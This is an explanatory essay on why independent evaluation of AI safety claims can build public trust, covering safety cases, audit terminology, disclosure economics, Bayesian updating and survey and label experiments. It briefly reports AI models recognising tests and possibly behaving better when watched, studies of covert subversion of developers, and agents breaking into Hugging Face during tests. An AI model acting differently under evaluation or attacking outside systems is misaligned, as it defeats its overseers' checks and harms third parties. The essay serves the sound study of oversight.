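# Why independent evaluation of AI safety claims is meant to build public trust, and what makes an evaluator credible

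## Safety claims, safety cases and the people who check them

Independent evaluation of AI safety claims means that people outside an AI company test or review what the company says about the safety of its systems. The claims that matter most concern frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Two leading developers, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), test their own models and publish results when they release one, often in a report called a system card. Readers mostly have to take the report on trust, because they usually cannot rerun the tests and cannot find out whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Publishing everything would not fix this, because some of the details would help attackers and many need an expert to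 interpret. Independent evaluation is meant to address the problem by giving the confidential material to someone who has the skill to understand it and no stake in a good result.

### Claims and the case for them

A safety claim is a developer's statement that a system, used in a stated way, keeps a stated risk within a stated limit. "Our model is safe" does not qualify because it names no use, risk or limit, so no test could show it to be false. Real claims tend to be more specific than that without fully meeting the definition. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces four claims about OpenAI's models that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, agreed to examine in November 2026: training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, strong tests do not bring out such subversion, the models have not attempted it during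 internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims are specific enough to be shown false, though the result depends heavily on who decides what makes a test "strong".

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in older fields such as nuclear power have long written safety cases, and AI developers have recently adopted the method. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in mid-September 2026 that the company now writes safety cases before any major run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expects to make a model meaningfully more capable.

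Suppose a company wants an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to maintain the company's software. The agent has to download code from the internet, but the company wants it to reach only a short list of approved sites.

The **claim** might read: "While the agent maintains our software, its data will reach a site that isn't on the approved list in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks."

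The **argument** is the set of reasons to believe that claim: all of the agent's traffic goes through a gateway, the gateway refuses every site not on the list, and the agent does not find a way around it.

The **evidence** supports each step. For the gateway, the company has the configuration file and a record of 500 attempts to reach forbidden sites, all of which failed. For the agent, it has 3,000 test tasks in which no data leaked. If the agent really did leak data in 1 task in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean tasks in a row would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%, so a clean run of that length is decent evidence that the true rate is lower. With 300 tasks, the same chance would be 74%, and a clean run would be very weak evidence.

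A **defeater** is a reason to doubt a step or a piece of evidence in the case. One defeater for the argument is that an approved site might forward requests to other sites. The data would then get out even though the gateway did exactly what the configuration file says.

Another defeater concerns the 3,000 tasks. The 5% figure assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does at work, but a model that can tell it is being tested may not. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the Anthropic model, released in 2025, told its evaluators it suspected a test or refused to answer about 13% of the time. Anthropic could not rule out that the model deceived less in tests partly because it recognized them.

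A defeater does not have to invalidate the safety case. The company can remove the forwarding site from the list and build tests that look more like ordinary work, or it can make a weaker claim. The dangerous defeaters are the ones nobody has thought of, and the engineers who designed the gateway are not the people most likely to think of them.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

Outsiders can check a case like this in several ways. People often mix up the terms for these checks, but Brundage and colleagues keep them distinct.

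An evaluation measures, characterises or analyses some property of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that researchers typically give the system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure what a model can do, such as hacking, and others look for bad behaviour. Putting the agent through 3,000 tasks and counting the leaks is an evaluation, and would be one even if the company had made no claim.

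Verification starts with a statement and checks whether it is true. In the example, a verifier would compare the gateway's configuration with its description in the safety case. The verifier would also check the logs to confirm that the company ran only 3,000 tasks, rather than running 3,400 and dropping the worst 400.

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) publish a common vocabulary for checks of this kind, *Conformity assessment* (2020). It uses "verification" for claims about events that have already happened or results already obtained, and "validation" for claims about an intended future use. Validation confirms that a claim is plausible, not that it is true. The company's claim about its agent is about the future. An outsider can verify that the tests took place and came out as reported, but predicting next year's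 behaviour from them remains a judgement, however many logs the outsider reads.

An audit is broader. Here it means that a third party uses non-public information to verify a developer's claims and practices against a standard. In the example, an auditor would want to know who may add a site to the approved list, whether anyone did so just before launch, and whether the staff who ran the tests could delay the release. ISO/IEC add that the requirements must exist before the audit starts, so that the auditor knows what information to collect.

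That condition is hard to meet in AI because the requirements are limited. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors need meaningful safety standards to audit against. The evaluators who spoke to NPR in September 2026 said that no standards governed how they work with the companies or what their reports include, although several organisations had voluntarily adopted a list of minimum operating conditions. Brundage and colleagues also point out that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, so they fall short of the paper's definition of an audit.

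### First, second and third parties

The ISO/IEC vocabulary also sorts checkers by their relation to the thing they check. A first party provides the thing or is the thing. The developer's own safety team is a clear example, but the category also includes investors, promoters and any outside consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control, so an assessment by someone from another firm can still be a self-assessment.

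A second party has a user's interest in what is being evaluated, as a bank does when it tests a model before buying it. ISO/IEC also counts consumer organisations and regulators who implement product laws to protect the public as second parties, on the grounds that they represent users.

A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest either. Both conditions have to hold.

People who write about AI use the term more loosely, and often call any outside checker a third party. Brundage and colleagues, for example, count the tests that British and American government institutes run on unreleased models as third-party assessment, though a strict reader of ISO/IEC might ask whether a government body represents the users. This does little harm as long as nobody treats the label as proof of anything. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority,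 and list impartiality, or freedom from bias and conflicts of interest, as a separate quality, so a checker can be independent without being impartial. For the debate over AI, an independent evaluator needs to be both. It is a person or body that tests or reviews a safety claim and is neither controlled by the developer nor rewarded for a favourable result.

### Who does the checking

Nonprofit research groups do much of the outside evaluation. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), in California, is best known for testing whether models can carry out complex tasks without human oversight. Apollo Research studies whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the developers' safeguards would catch them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce's work at OpenAI is to look for gaps in the company's own alignment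 tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, measures what models can do in biology, where the worry is that they might help someone build a weapon.

Governments have their own evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before their developers release them, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work.

Commercial firms are the newest evaluators. Accenture, the consulting company, evaluates Anthropic's models through its specialist AI business, Faculty. The work includes red-teaming, which AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* describes as deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to expose its flaws. NPR reported that Accenture also has a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote the AI company's tools to businesses. ISO/IEC count promoters of a product among its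 first parties, so it is debatable whether Accenture is a third party.

### From last-minute tests to evaluators on the premises

Outside testing of frontier models began small. In 2022 Beth Barnes left OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should be developing evaluations, and founded the group that became METR. According to TIME, the group first set out to learn whether a model could earn money, buy computing power and use it to copy itself. Her team gave each model every advantage it could, including the best prompts and extra training on the relevant skills. If the model still made no progress, the team was fairly confident that the released version would fail too. By early 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had both worked with METR. The tests still had acknowledged limits, and METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME that "the evals are not ready."

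Governments took an interest at about the same time. In November 2023, at a summit in Britain, 29 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration that developers of the most powerful systems have a responsibility to test them for safety. The British and American institutes went on to test models before release and, according to Brundage and colleagues, found safety problems that developers then fixed. By 2025, outside results were appearing alongside a developer's own. The UK institute and Apollo Research each tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found, as Anthropic had, that the model was much better than its predecessors at recognising when it was being tested.

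These checks were short and came late in a model's development. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio had even less time with Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026. It was supposed to get five business days, got four, and narrowed its assessment. According to the voluntary conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

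More days would help, but a test just before release still covers only the finished product. It cannot show how the company trained the model, and it comes too late to prevent any harm the model does inside the company first. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm even if no customer ever uses it. Altman made a related point in September 2026 when he said the industry's older safety frameworks had focused on the deployment of finished models and paid less attention to what happens while a company is building them.

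Calls for deeper independent scrutiny grew in 2026. In January Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a think tank that promotes outside audits but does not conduct them. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, that companies "kind of write their own rules". In June Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. That summer, AI agents attacked outside organisations during tests. In the most notorious case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

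On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive responded with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the industry must slow the rate at which it makes models more capable, and as a first step he asked every frontier company to take in embedded evaluators, who are independent but work inside a developer with access close to that of its own staff. Amodei wanted them to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as completed models. Without them, he argued, nobody could verify a promise to slow down. He cited the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic committed to this step at once, whatever its competitors did.

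Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and said that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September. Eleven days later, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord in which they pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. By 15 October, a METR team had started work with access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. It is disputed whether the pilot fulfils the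 pledge Altman made in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found it much more restrictive than his pledge, and thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the commitment remained unmet.

All of this was voluntary. NPR reported at the end of September that no law required frontier developers to let outside evaluators in, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommended it. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators one of five elements of future legislation.

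## Why a check by someone other than the developer can justify trust

Companies can let evaluators in, voluntarily or because a law requires it, but they cannot make the public trust them. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture she gave in March 2009, the philosopher Onora O'Neill concluded that an audit is not worth having if it encourages people to trust someone who doesn't deserve it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

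Trust is an attitude, roughly that of thinking well enough of someone to accept some vulnerability to them, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Trustworthiness is a property of the trusted person or institution. It depends on whether they are honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand, and on what motivates them.

People often misjudge who or what deserves their trust. O'Neill mentions the professional investors who gave billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and the parents who refused the MMR vaccine for their children because they wrongly thought it more dangerous than measles.

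Opinion polls measure how much people trust a group. In 2007, 90% of British respondents told the pollster Ipsos MORI that they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. These results give very little help to a patient deciding whether to believe a particular doctor, and a poll about AI companies would give very little help to someone deciding whether to believe a particular company.

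O'Neill thinks people usually need to judge a particular claim or commitment, and rarely need to judge whether a whole profession or institution is trustworthy. Safety claims suit this approach well because they specify a use, a risk and a limit. Someone could have good reason to believe that a company's software agent leaks data in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, and still distrust everything the company says about its effect on jobs.

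Untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy, since a lie that everyone can detect doesn't work. A careless developer's system card may look much like a careful one's. The public therefore needs indirect evidence, and O'Neill treats audits as one source of it. An audit pressures the people being audited to behave better, and it helps less expert people decide whom to believe. Brundage and colleagues hope for the first effect in AI, where a company that expects an independent review may invest in safeguards earlier. But the public can judge a safety claim better only if the audit also helps them decide whom to believe.

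According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust is well-grounded only if the trusted party is trustworthy, but it can sometimes be justified even when the party is not. For example, a careful evaluator may pass a system that later causes harm. The people who relied on that evaluation would have been misled by good evidence, but their trust would still have been reasonable.

### The argument in premises

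The case for independent evaluation runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer knows much more than the public about its system.
2. The developer gains from a favourable verdict, and its staff are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes.
3. Much of the evidence must stay confidential or takes an expert to read.
4. An evaluator without the developer's stake and habits of thought can see this evidence and report a conclusion.
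5. The public can tell that the evaluator is of this kind.

If all five hold, the evaluator's verdict gives the public a better reason to believe or reject a safety claim than the developer's word does. None is obviously false, but each needs qualification.

### Used cars and AI models

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof gave the classic account of a market in which sellers know more than buyers. His example was the used car market, in which bad cars are called lemons.

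Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the cars for sale are good and half are lemons. A good car is worth $10,000 to its owner and $11,000 to a buyer, and a lemon is worth $4,000 to its owner and $5,000 to a buyer. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value to buyers, which is $8,000. At that price the owners of good cars keep them, a mechanism that *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) summarises. Buyers work out that only lemons remain, and the price drops to $5,000 or less. The good cars go unsold, even though each is worth $1,000 more to a buyer than to its owner.

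Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in AI. Responsible developers spend more on safety, but less cautious rivals can make similar claims while spending less. If customers can't tell the difference, they won't reward the careful company for the extra spending.

The comparison is imperfect because Akerlof's owner knows whether the car is a lemon, whereas Brundage and colleagues stress that AI developers have a limited ability to understand and anticipate the risks of their own systems. The first premise is therefore true of how the company trained and tested the model, but the company may not know whether the model is safe. An evaluator sometimes has to discover things that nobody knew, which is harder than getting a seller to admit what they already know.

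The other difference is that the buyer of a lemon bears most of the loss, while a dangerous model can harm people who never bought it. Even customers with perfect information might not pay for enough safety to protect everyone else, so governments and insurers need the information too.

### The developer's stake in the answer

The company that wants to release a model quickly also decides whether the model is too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, and describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning from another industry, saying that commercial pressures overrode safety concerns and regulators deferred too much to a manufacturer that certified its own work.

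A disaster would hurt the company too, which gives it a reason to be careful, and customers rely on brand names partly for that reason. But reputation only disciplines a seller if customers can connect failures to the product. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics of product information, points out that a driver may struggle to establish why the brakes wore out early, and a patient may not know whether the hospital's staff caused a bad outcome. Experience is also of little use for things people rarely buy, such as open heart surgery. The failures that worry AI safety researchers most are rare and severe, so relying on customers to learn from experience would be dangerous.

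A careless developer can also damage its competitors' reputations. Brundage and colleagues note that distrust after the 2008 Chinese milk scandal extended to other companies and lasted for years.

Confirmation bias would remain even if nobody had money at stake. An engineer who has spent a year building a gateway expects it to work, and may read an ambiguous log as a success. Groups can make this worse. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and together explain away warnings.

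The developer's own tests are still useful evidence. Its staff know the system best, and a bad result that they publish is especially believable because it goes against their interests. A good result from them is weaker evidence than the same result from someone with nothing to gain.

### Why not publish the evidence?

If the problem is that the developer knows things the public doesn't, the developer could publish them. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, sellers would voluntarily disclose what they know.

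Suppose five developers have systems with safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each can prove its score for free. If they all stay silent, the public assumes that each system has the average score, 3. The developer with the 5 therefore publishes its score. The average of the other four is 2.5, so the developers with the 4 and the 3 have reason to publish as well. That leaves the 2 and the 1, with an average of 1.5, so the developer with the 2 publishes. The last developer can stay silent, but the public can still infer that its score is 1.

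Economists call this unravelling. In Milgrom's version, a buyer who can detect missing information assumes that it is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. As Dranove and Jin explain, compulsory disclosure would then be a waste of money. An independent evaluator would also seem unnecessary.

This argument assumes that Milgrom's salesman can conceal data but "cannot misreport" them. Milgrom suggests that a product demonstration might verify the information, or that truth-in-advertising laws might keep the salesman honest. Without something of this sort, the argument fails at the first step. The company with the 1 announces that it has a 5, and the company that really has a 5 cannot set itself apart. Suspicion of silence doesn't help, because every company reports a score.

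Safety claims are hard to demonstrate. A customer can watch an agent fix a bug, but can't tell by watching whether it leaks data in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. The logs of 3,000 test tasks would be good evidence if the customer could read them and knew that the company hadn't dropped the bad ones. Someone outside the company has to check that. Dranove and Jin note that economists who study sellers' disclosure often assume a third-party certifier who can verify what the seller reports.

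So the disclosure results actually help the case for independent evaluation. Once a developer can get a credible check cheaply, its refusal to get one becomes a reason for suspicion. How much suspicion depends on the other assumptions behind unravelling, and Dranove and Jin list eight, several of which look bad for AI:

- Disclosure has to be free. When it costs something, only sellers above some level of quality disclose, so the silent group contains mediocre products as well as terrible ones. An AI evaluation takes up staff time and computing power.
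- Sellers have to know the quality of their own products completely, and AI developers don't.
- Quality has to run along a single scale. A model might be very hard to misuse in biology and still be careless with private data.
- The audience has to draw the right conclusion from silence. Many people will never notice that a report is missing.

Confidentiality also gives honest developers a reason to stay silent. Companies already withhold details of how someone might use a model to build biological or chemical weapons, and Brundage and colleagues accept that such secrecy is often legitimate. But a developer with something to hide can give the same excuse, and readers can't tell the two apart, whereas an evaluator who reads the confidential file can. The third premise is sound for this kind of material, but it doesn't cover everything companies keep to themselves, and Brundage and colleagues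 think companies could and should publish more.

Forcing companies to publish their findings can discourage them from investigating. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that studies side effects less because it would have to disclose the results. An AI company might likewise skip a test whose result could embarrass it. An evaluator who chooses the tests at least partly prevents this.

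Even a developer with true and provable good news may do better to let someone else announce it. Harbaugh and To (2005), in *False Modesty*, modelled people disclosing good news to an audience that has some information of its own about them. They found that, among people with good news, the weakest have the most reason to announce it, so announcing it can look bad. If a third party discloses the news, the person looks less eager. Harbaugh and To tested the idea by looking at when academics call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabi.

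### What developers say outside evaluators are for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, lists three functions of third-party assessment in its August 2025 report, *Third-Party Assessments*.

**Confirmation** means examining the developer's own work. The outsiders may rerun its tests, review their design, or check whether the results support the conclusion. When they check the conclusion, they look for mistakes such as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, or dismissing data that don't support a claim.

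**Robustness** means testing the same safety claim by different methods, which the outsiders choose. This includes deliberate attempts to get past the model's safeguards.

**Supplementation** means adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might help design a test that the company's engineers could not write.

Supplementation, confirmation and robustness are all useful to the developer, but they don't give the public equally good reasons for trust. Supplementation improves the developer's self-assessment, and the Forum describes it as less about evaluating safety claims. Confirmation gives people reason to think that the developer did the work it describes and reasoned properly from the results. Robustness can also reveal a fault in the developer's whole approach. According to the Forum, confidence grows when several independent parties reach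 similar conclusions through different methods.

The report says that outside assessments complement internal safety work but do not replace it, which seems right. It is easier to dispute its account of who controls those assessments, in which developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals" and give them only the minimum information necessary. There are good security reasons to limit access, but the fourth premise is doubtful if the company with a stake in the verdict also decides what information is necessary, because the evaluator may never see the evidence that would have changed the conclusion.

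Brundage and colleagues argue that a company's statements lack credibility even though they draw on inside access, and that outsiders who may be more credible often don't have that access. The embedded arrangements of autumn 2026 are an attempt to combine access and credibility in one person.

The fourth premise also allows for an evaluator with faults. An organisation that raises money by warning people about AI gains nothing from a favourable result, so it meets that part of the definition of independence, but it might be reluctant to pass any system. If it failed every system, the public would learn nothing from its verdicts, just as they would learn nothing from an evaluator that passed every system.

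### How much a pass should change anyone's mind

There is a formula for this:

odds of "safe" after a pass = odds of "safe" before × P(pass if safe) / P(pass if unsafe)

Odds of 4 to 1 mean four chances that the system is safe for every one that it isn't, which is a probability of 80%. P(pass if safe) is the probability that a safe system passes the check, and P(pass if unsafe) is the probability that an unsafe one does. The formula is the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence. Milgrom uses the same rule to define good news. A signal that is equally likely whatever the product's quality is neutral, and should not change anyone's beliefs.

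As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the odds that a system is safe start at 4 to 1. The developer's own check passes 98% of safe systems and 70% of unsafe ones. If the system passes, the odds that it is safe become 4 × 0.98 / 0.70 = 5.6 to 1, or a probability of about 85%.

An independent evaluator then tests the system by different methods. Among systems that have already passed the developer's check, this evaluator passes 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones. If the system passes this test too, the odds that it is safe rise to 5.6 × 0.90 / 0.20 = 25.2, a probability of about 96%.

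An outsider who only repeats the developer's tests adds little evidence. An unsafe system that passed those tests once will probably pass them again, so this outsider passes 98% of the safe systems and 95% of the unsafe ones. The odds that a system is safe rise from 5.6 to 1 to about 5.8 to 1, which is still a probability of roughly 85%.

It may be easier to picture 1,000 systems:

| Systems remaining | Safe | Unsafe | Share that are safe |
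|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| After passing the developer's check | 784 | 140 | 85% |
| After also passing the independent check | 706 | 28 | 96% |
| After passing a repeat of the developer's tests instead | 768 | 133 | 85% |

The independent evaluator is worse than the developer at recognising safe systems, and fails 78 of them. Its check is still valuable because it catches 112 of the 140 unsafe systems that the developer missed, while the repeat catches only 7.

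An evaluator can give the public more reason for trust without being better than the developer at catching unsafe systems, provided its errors differ from the developer's. Suppose it has the same rates as the developer, 98% and 70%, but makes its mistakes on different systems. A pass would then raise the odds to 5.6 × 1.4 = 7.84, a probability of 89%, which is a bigger gain than the repeat provides.

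The example assumes that the developer ran its tests properly and reported the results honestly. If the public doubts either, repeating the tests is more useful. The Forum says that replication often reveals errors in how the original team carried out a test, surprising sensitivity to small changes in wording, or a biased scoring method. But repeating the tests can't find a danger that the original tests were unable to detect.

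A failure should also change people's minds, and a pass is informative only because the system could have failed. If the system passes the developer's check and then fails the independent one, the odds fall to 5.6 × 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.7, a probability of 41%.

People also start with different levels of confidence. A sceptic who begins at odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, should move to 26% after the developer's pass and to 61% after the independent one. That is a large change, but the sceptic can still reasonably refuse to risk much on the system.

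### Whether the public can tell

The calculation assumes that people know whether the evaluator is independent. Suppose a reader thinks the evaluator is equally likely to be the independent one in the example or one that only repeats the developer's tests. Averaged over the two possibilities, the reader should expect it to pass 94% of safe systems and 57.5% of unsafe ones. A pass then raises the odds that the system is safe from 5.6 to about 9.2, a probability of 90%. More than half of the gain is lost, even if the evaluator really was independent and did everything right.

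The fifth premise is probably the weakest. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, developers' system cards often left out outside evaluators' methods and sometimes didn't name the evaluators, which left readers unable to judge them. The public also rarely saw the terms of the evaluators' contracts.

Calling an evaluator a third party isn't enough to justify trust. Dranove and Jin observe that a certifier's separation from the manufacturer may give consumers the impression that its information is more trustworthy than advertising, but whether the information is more trustworthy depends on the certifier's incentives. The impression is only an attitude of trust, which a company could create by hiring a firm with a reassuring name.

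O'Neill also argues that people can only use evidence they understand. Many patients can't follow the consent forms doctors give them, and their signatures protect the doctor without helping them judge whether the doctor deserves trust. Simplifying the evidence can go wrong too. School league tables that count exam passes are easy to read, but they treat grades in every subject as equivalent. An AI evaluator has a similar choice between a technical report that few people can follow and a one-word verdict that doesn't show what the evaluator tested.

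The public can partly judge whether to trust an evaluation without assessing the AI system itself. O'Neill's sensible shopper knows little about computers but can judge the specification, the brand and the guarantee. Similarly, someone who knows little about AI can ask who chose the tests, what the evaluator was allowed to see, whether it was free to publish a failure, and whether it has ever failed anyone. A developer and an evaluator could answer these questions in a page of plain English. Judging whether the tests would have caught a real fault is much harder, and most people will need another expert to do it.

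## Whether independent checks change what the public believes

Someone who applied Bayes' theorem would trust a system more after it passed an independent check. Researchers can measure whether real people do, but so far have mostly measured whether people like the idea of a check.

### What people say they want

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security, asked American adults who should test the safety of AI systems before release. Independent experts were chosen by 72%, the government by 48% and each company by 37% (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Respondents could apparently choose more than one answer, since the figures total 157%.

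Support was even higher in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 US adults in June 2026, where 89% supported requiring independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The same share supported requiring companies to publish their safety test results.

Support as lopsided as this partly reflects the question. Verasight's four answers, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", account for everyone, so the poll apparently had no "not sure" option. In the same month, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that favours regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters. It first told them that supporters said government tests would catch serious risks and critics said they could slow American AI development. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows 59% in favour of government testing, 23% against and 18% not sure. The two polls asked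 about different testers, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

AIPI also asked people to choose between policies. They preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and standards set and checked by the government to standards set and checked by the companies themselves by 62% to 24%. Neither question offered an evaluator from outside both government and industry. It seems safe to conclude that most Americans don't want AI companies to check themselves, but which outside evaluator they prefer depends on the options they are given.

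In a larger study that asked about trust directly, researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the audit firm KPMG, surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. They asked people whether they agreed with eight statements that began "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if…". KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports 83% agreement overall. The statement ending "it is assured by an independent third party" got 74%, the lowest of the eight. The other seven all got at least 82%, including 86% for the right to keep one's data out of the system. KPMG sells assurance services, so it had no obvious reason to want this result.

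### Why a preference isn't a change of mind

People answering the KPMG question are predicting how they would react to a check they haven't seen, and they can agree without giving anything up. Someone could sincerely want independent tests but never hear about one, or hear that a system had passed and not believe it. They might also be reassured by a pass but ignore a failure, in which case the tests could only raise their trust.

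Verasight's poll suggests that people can be nearly unanimous about wanting a review and still not know whom to believe in a real dispute. Verasight also asked people whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. Of those asked, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, while 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Similarly, KPMG found that 83% of people didn't know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country.

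Testing hasn't clearly raised public trust either. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,152 US adults, describes trust in AI as low and largely unchanged over the past year. Outside evaluators were already testing models during that time, but most people had probably never heard of their work, so we can't safely conclude that it made no difference.

To find out whether an independent check changes what people believe, researchers have to show some people its result and compare their beliefs with those of people who haven't seen it. The closest studies in AI are experiments on certification labels.

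### Experiments with labels

Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 Swiss adults, matched to the census for age and gender. Each participant picked two imaginary uses of AI, one with high stakes, such as a medical diagnosis, and one with low stakes, such as music recommendations. For each, they answered "how much would you trust the AI in the scenario presented?" on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label that covers security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Participants rated both systems again as if each had earned the label.

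With a label, average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. People still trusted labelled high-stakes systems less than unlabelled low-stakes ones.

The study's design probably exaggerates the label's effect. All participants rated the same systems twice with only the label changed, so they could easily guess what the researchers were looking for, and no control group gave a second rating without the label. The foundation behind the label also paid CHF 2,500 towards the study, although the researchers say they worked independently of it.

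When the researchers asked participants who should award such a label, 49% of the answers named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), an interview study about AI labels, however, found mixed preferences between self-certification and third-party certification.

A stricter experiment found almost no effect. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could give some of it to an adviser to invest. Each person saw only one adviser, either a human or one of three versions of a robo-adviser, which is software that invests on a client's behalf. One version had no assurance, one had a mathematical proof that it worked correctly, and one had a certificate from TÜV, a German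 inspection body best known for checking cars.

| Robo-adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average sum invested |
|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 3.16 | €51,700 |
| TÜV certificate | 3.06 | €54,500 |
| Mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,000 |

The differences in both columns are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers then told participants how the investment had turned out, which substantially changed their trust. Tausch and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which AI certification labels had no effect. The researchers who ran it explained the result by saying that a label can raise trust in a system people doubt, but not in one they already think well enough of.

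The wording may also matter. The description of the TÜV certificate for FinBot, the robo-adviser, included a warning that it "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". The same is true of most certificates, and a participant who took the warning seriously had little reason to give FinBot more money.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, used much warmer wording and got much warmer results. They ran three experiments with 128, 232 and 846 participants, most of whom had to imagine applying for a job through an AI screening tool. People who saw a label rated the AI's competence between 0.8 and 2.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who did not. The smallest gain came from the largest experiment, which was also the only one with a representative sample, drawn from the UK population.

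Participants in that experiment read that a panel of experts had verified that the labelled system met criteria for trustworthy AI. They were then asked whether they trusted it, so it is unsurprising that they trusted it a bit more. The comparison group read that their system "has not received a certification label", so part of the gap may be distrust of the unlabelled system. de Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less, which is roughly what the economics of disclosure predicts.

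The most worrying result comes from their second experiment, in which some participants saw a simple label and others saw a version that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The longer label raised ratings of competence by about another half a point, even though it involved no additional testing. Knowing the criteria is useful, but a certifier with useless tests could list the same seven principles.

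These experiments all measure trust, but they can't measure whether the system or the certifier deserved it, because the systems were imaginary. No participant had to tell a good certifier from a useless one.

### Restaurants and accountants

No published study appears to have measured how the public reacts to an actual evaluation of a frontier model. Such a study wouldn't be very hard to run. Researchers could take a specific safety claim, show some people only the developer's account, show others both that account and an outside evaluator's findings, and ask everyone how likely the claim is to be true. They would need to include bad findings as well as good ones. Until someone does this, the best evidence about real checks comes from other industries.

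Los Angeles County had inspected restaurant kitchens for years before 1998, when it introduced cards that showed the result as an A, B or C in the restaurant's window. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) used tax data on restaurants' sales and found that demand became sensitive to changes in hygiene after the cards were introduced. Inspection scores also went up, and Jin and Leslie estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

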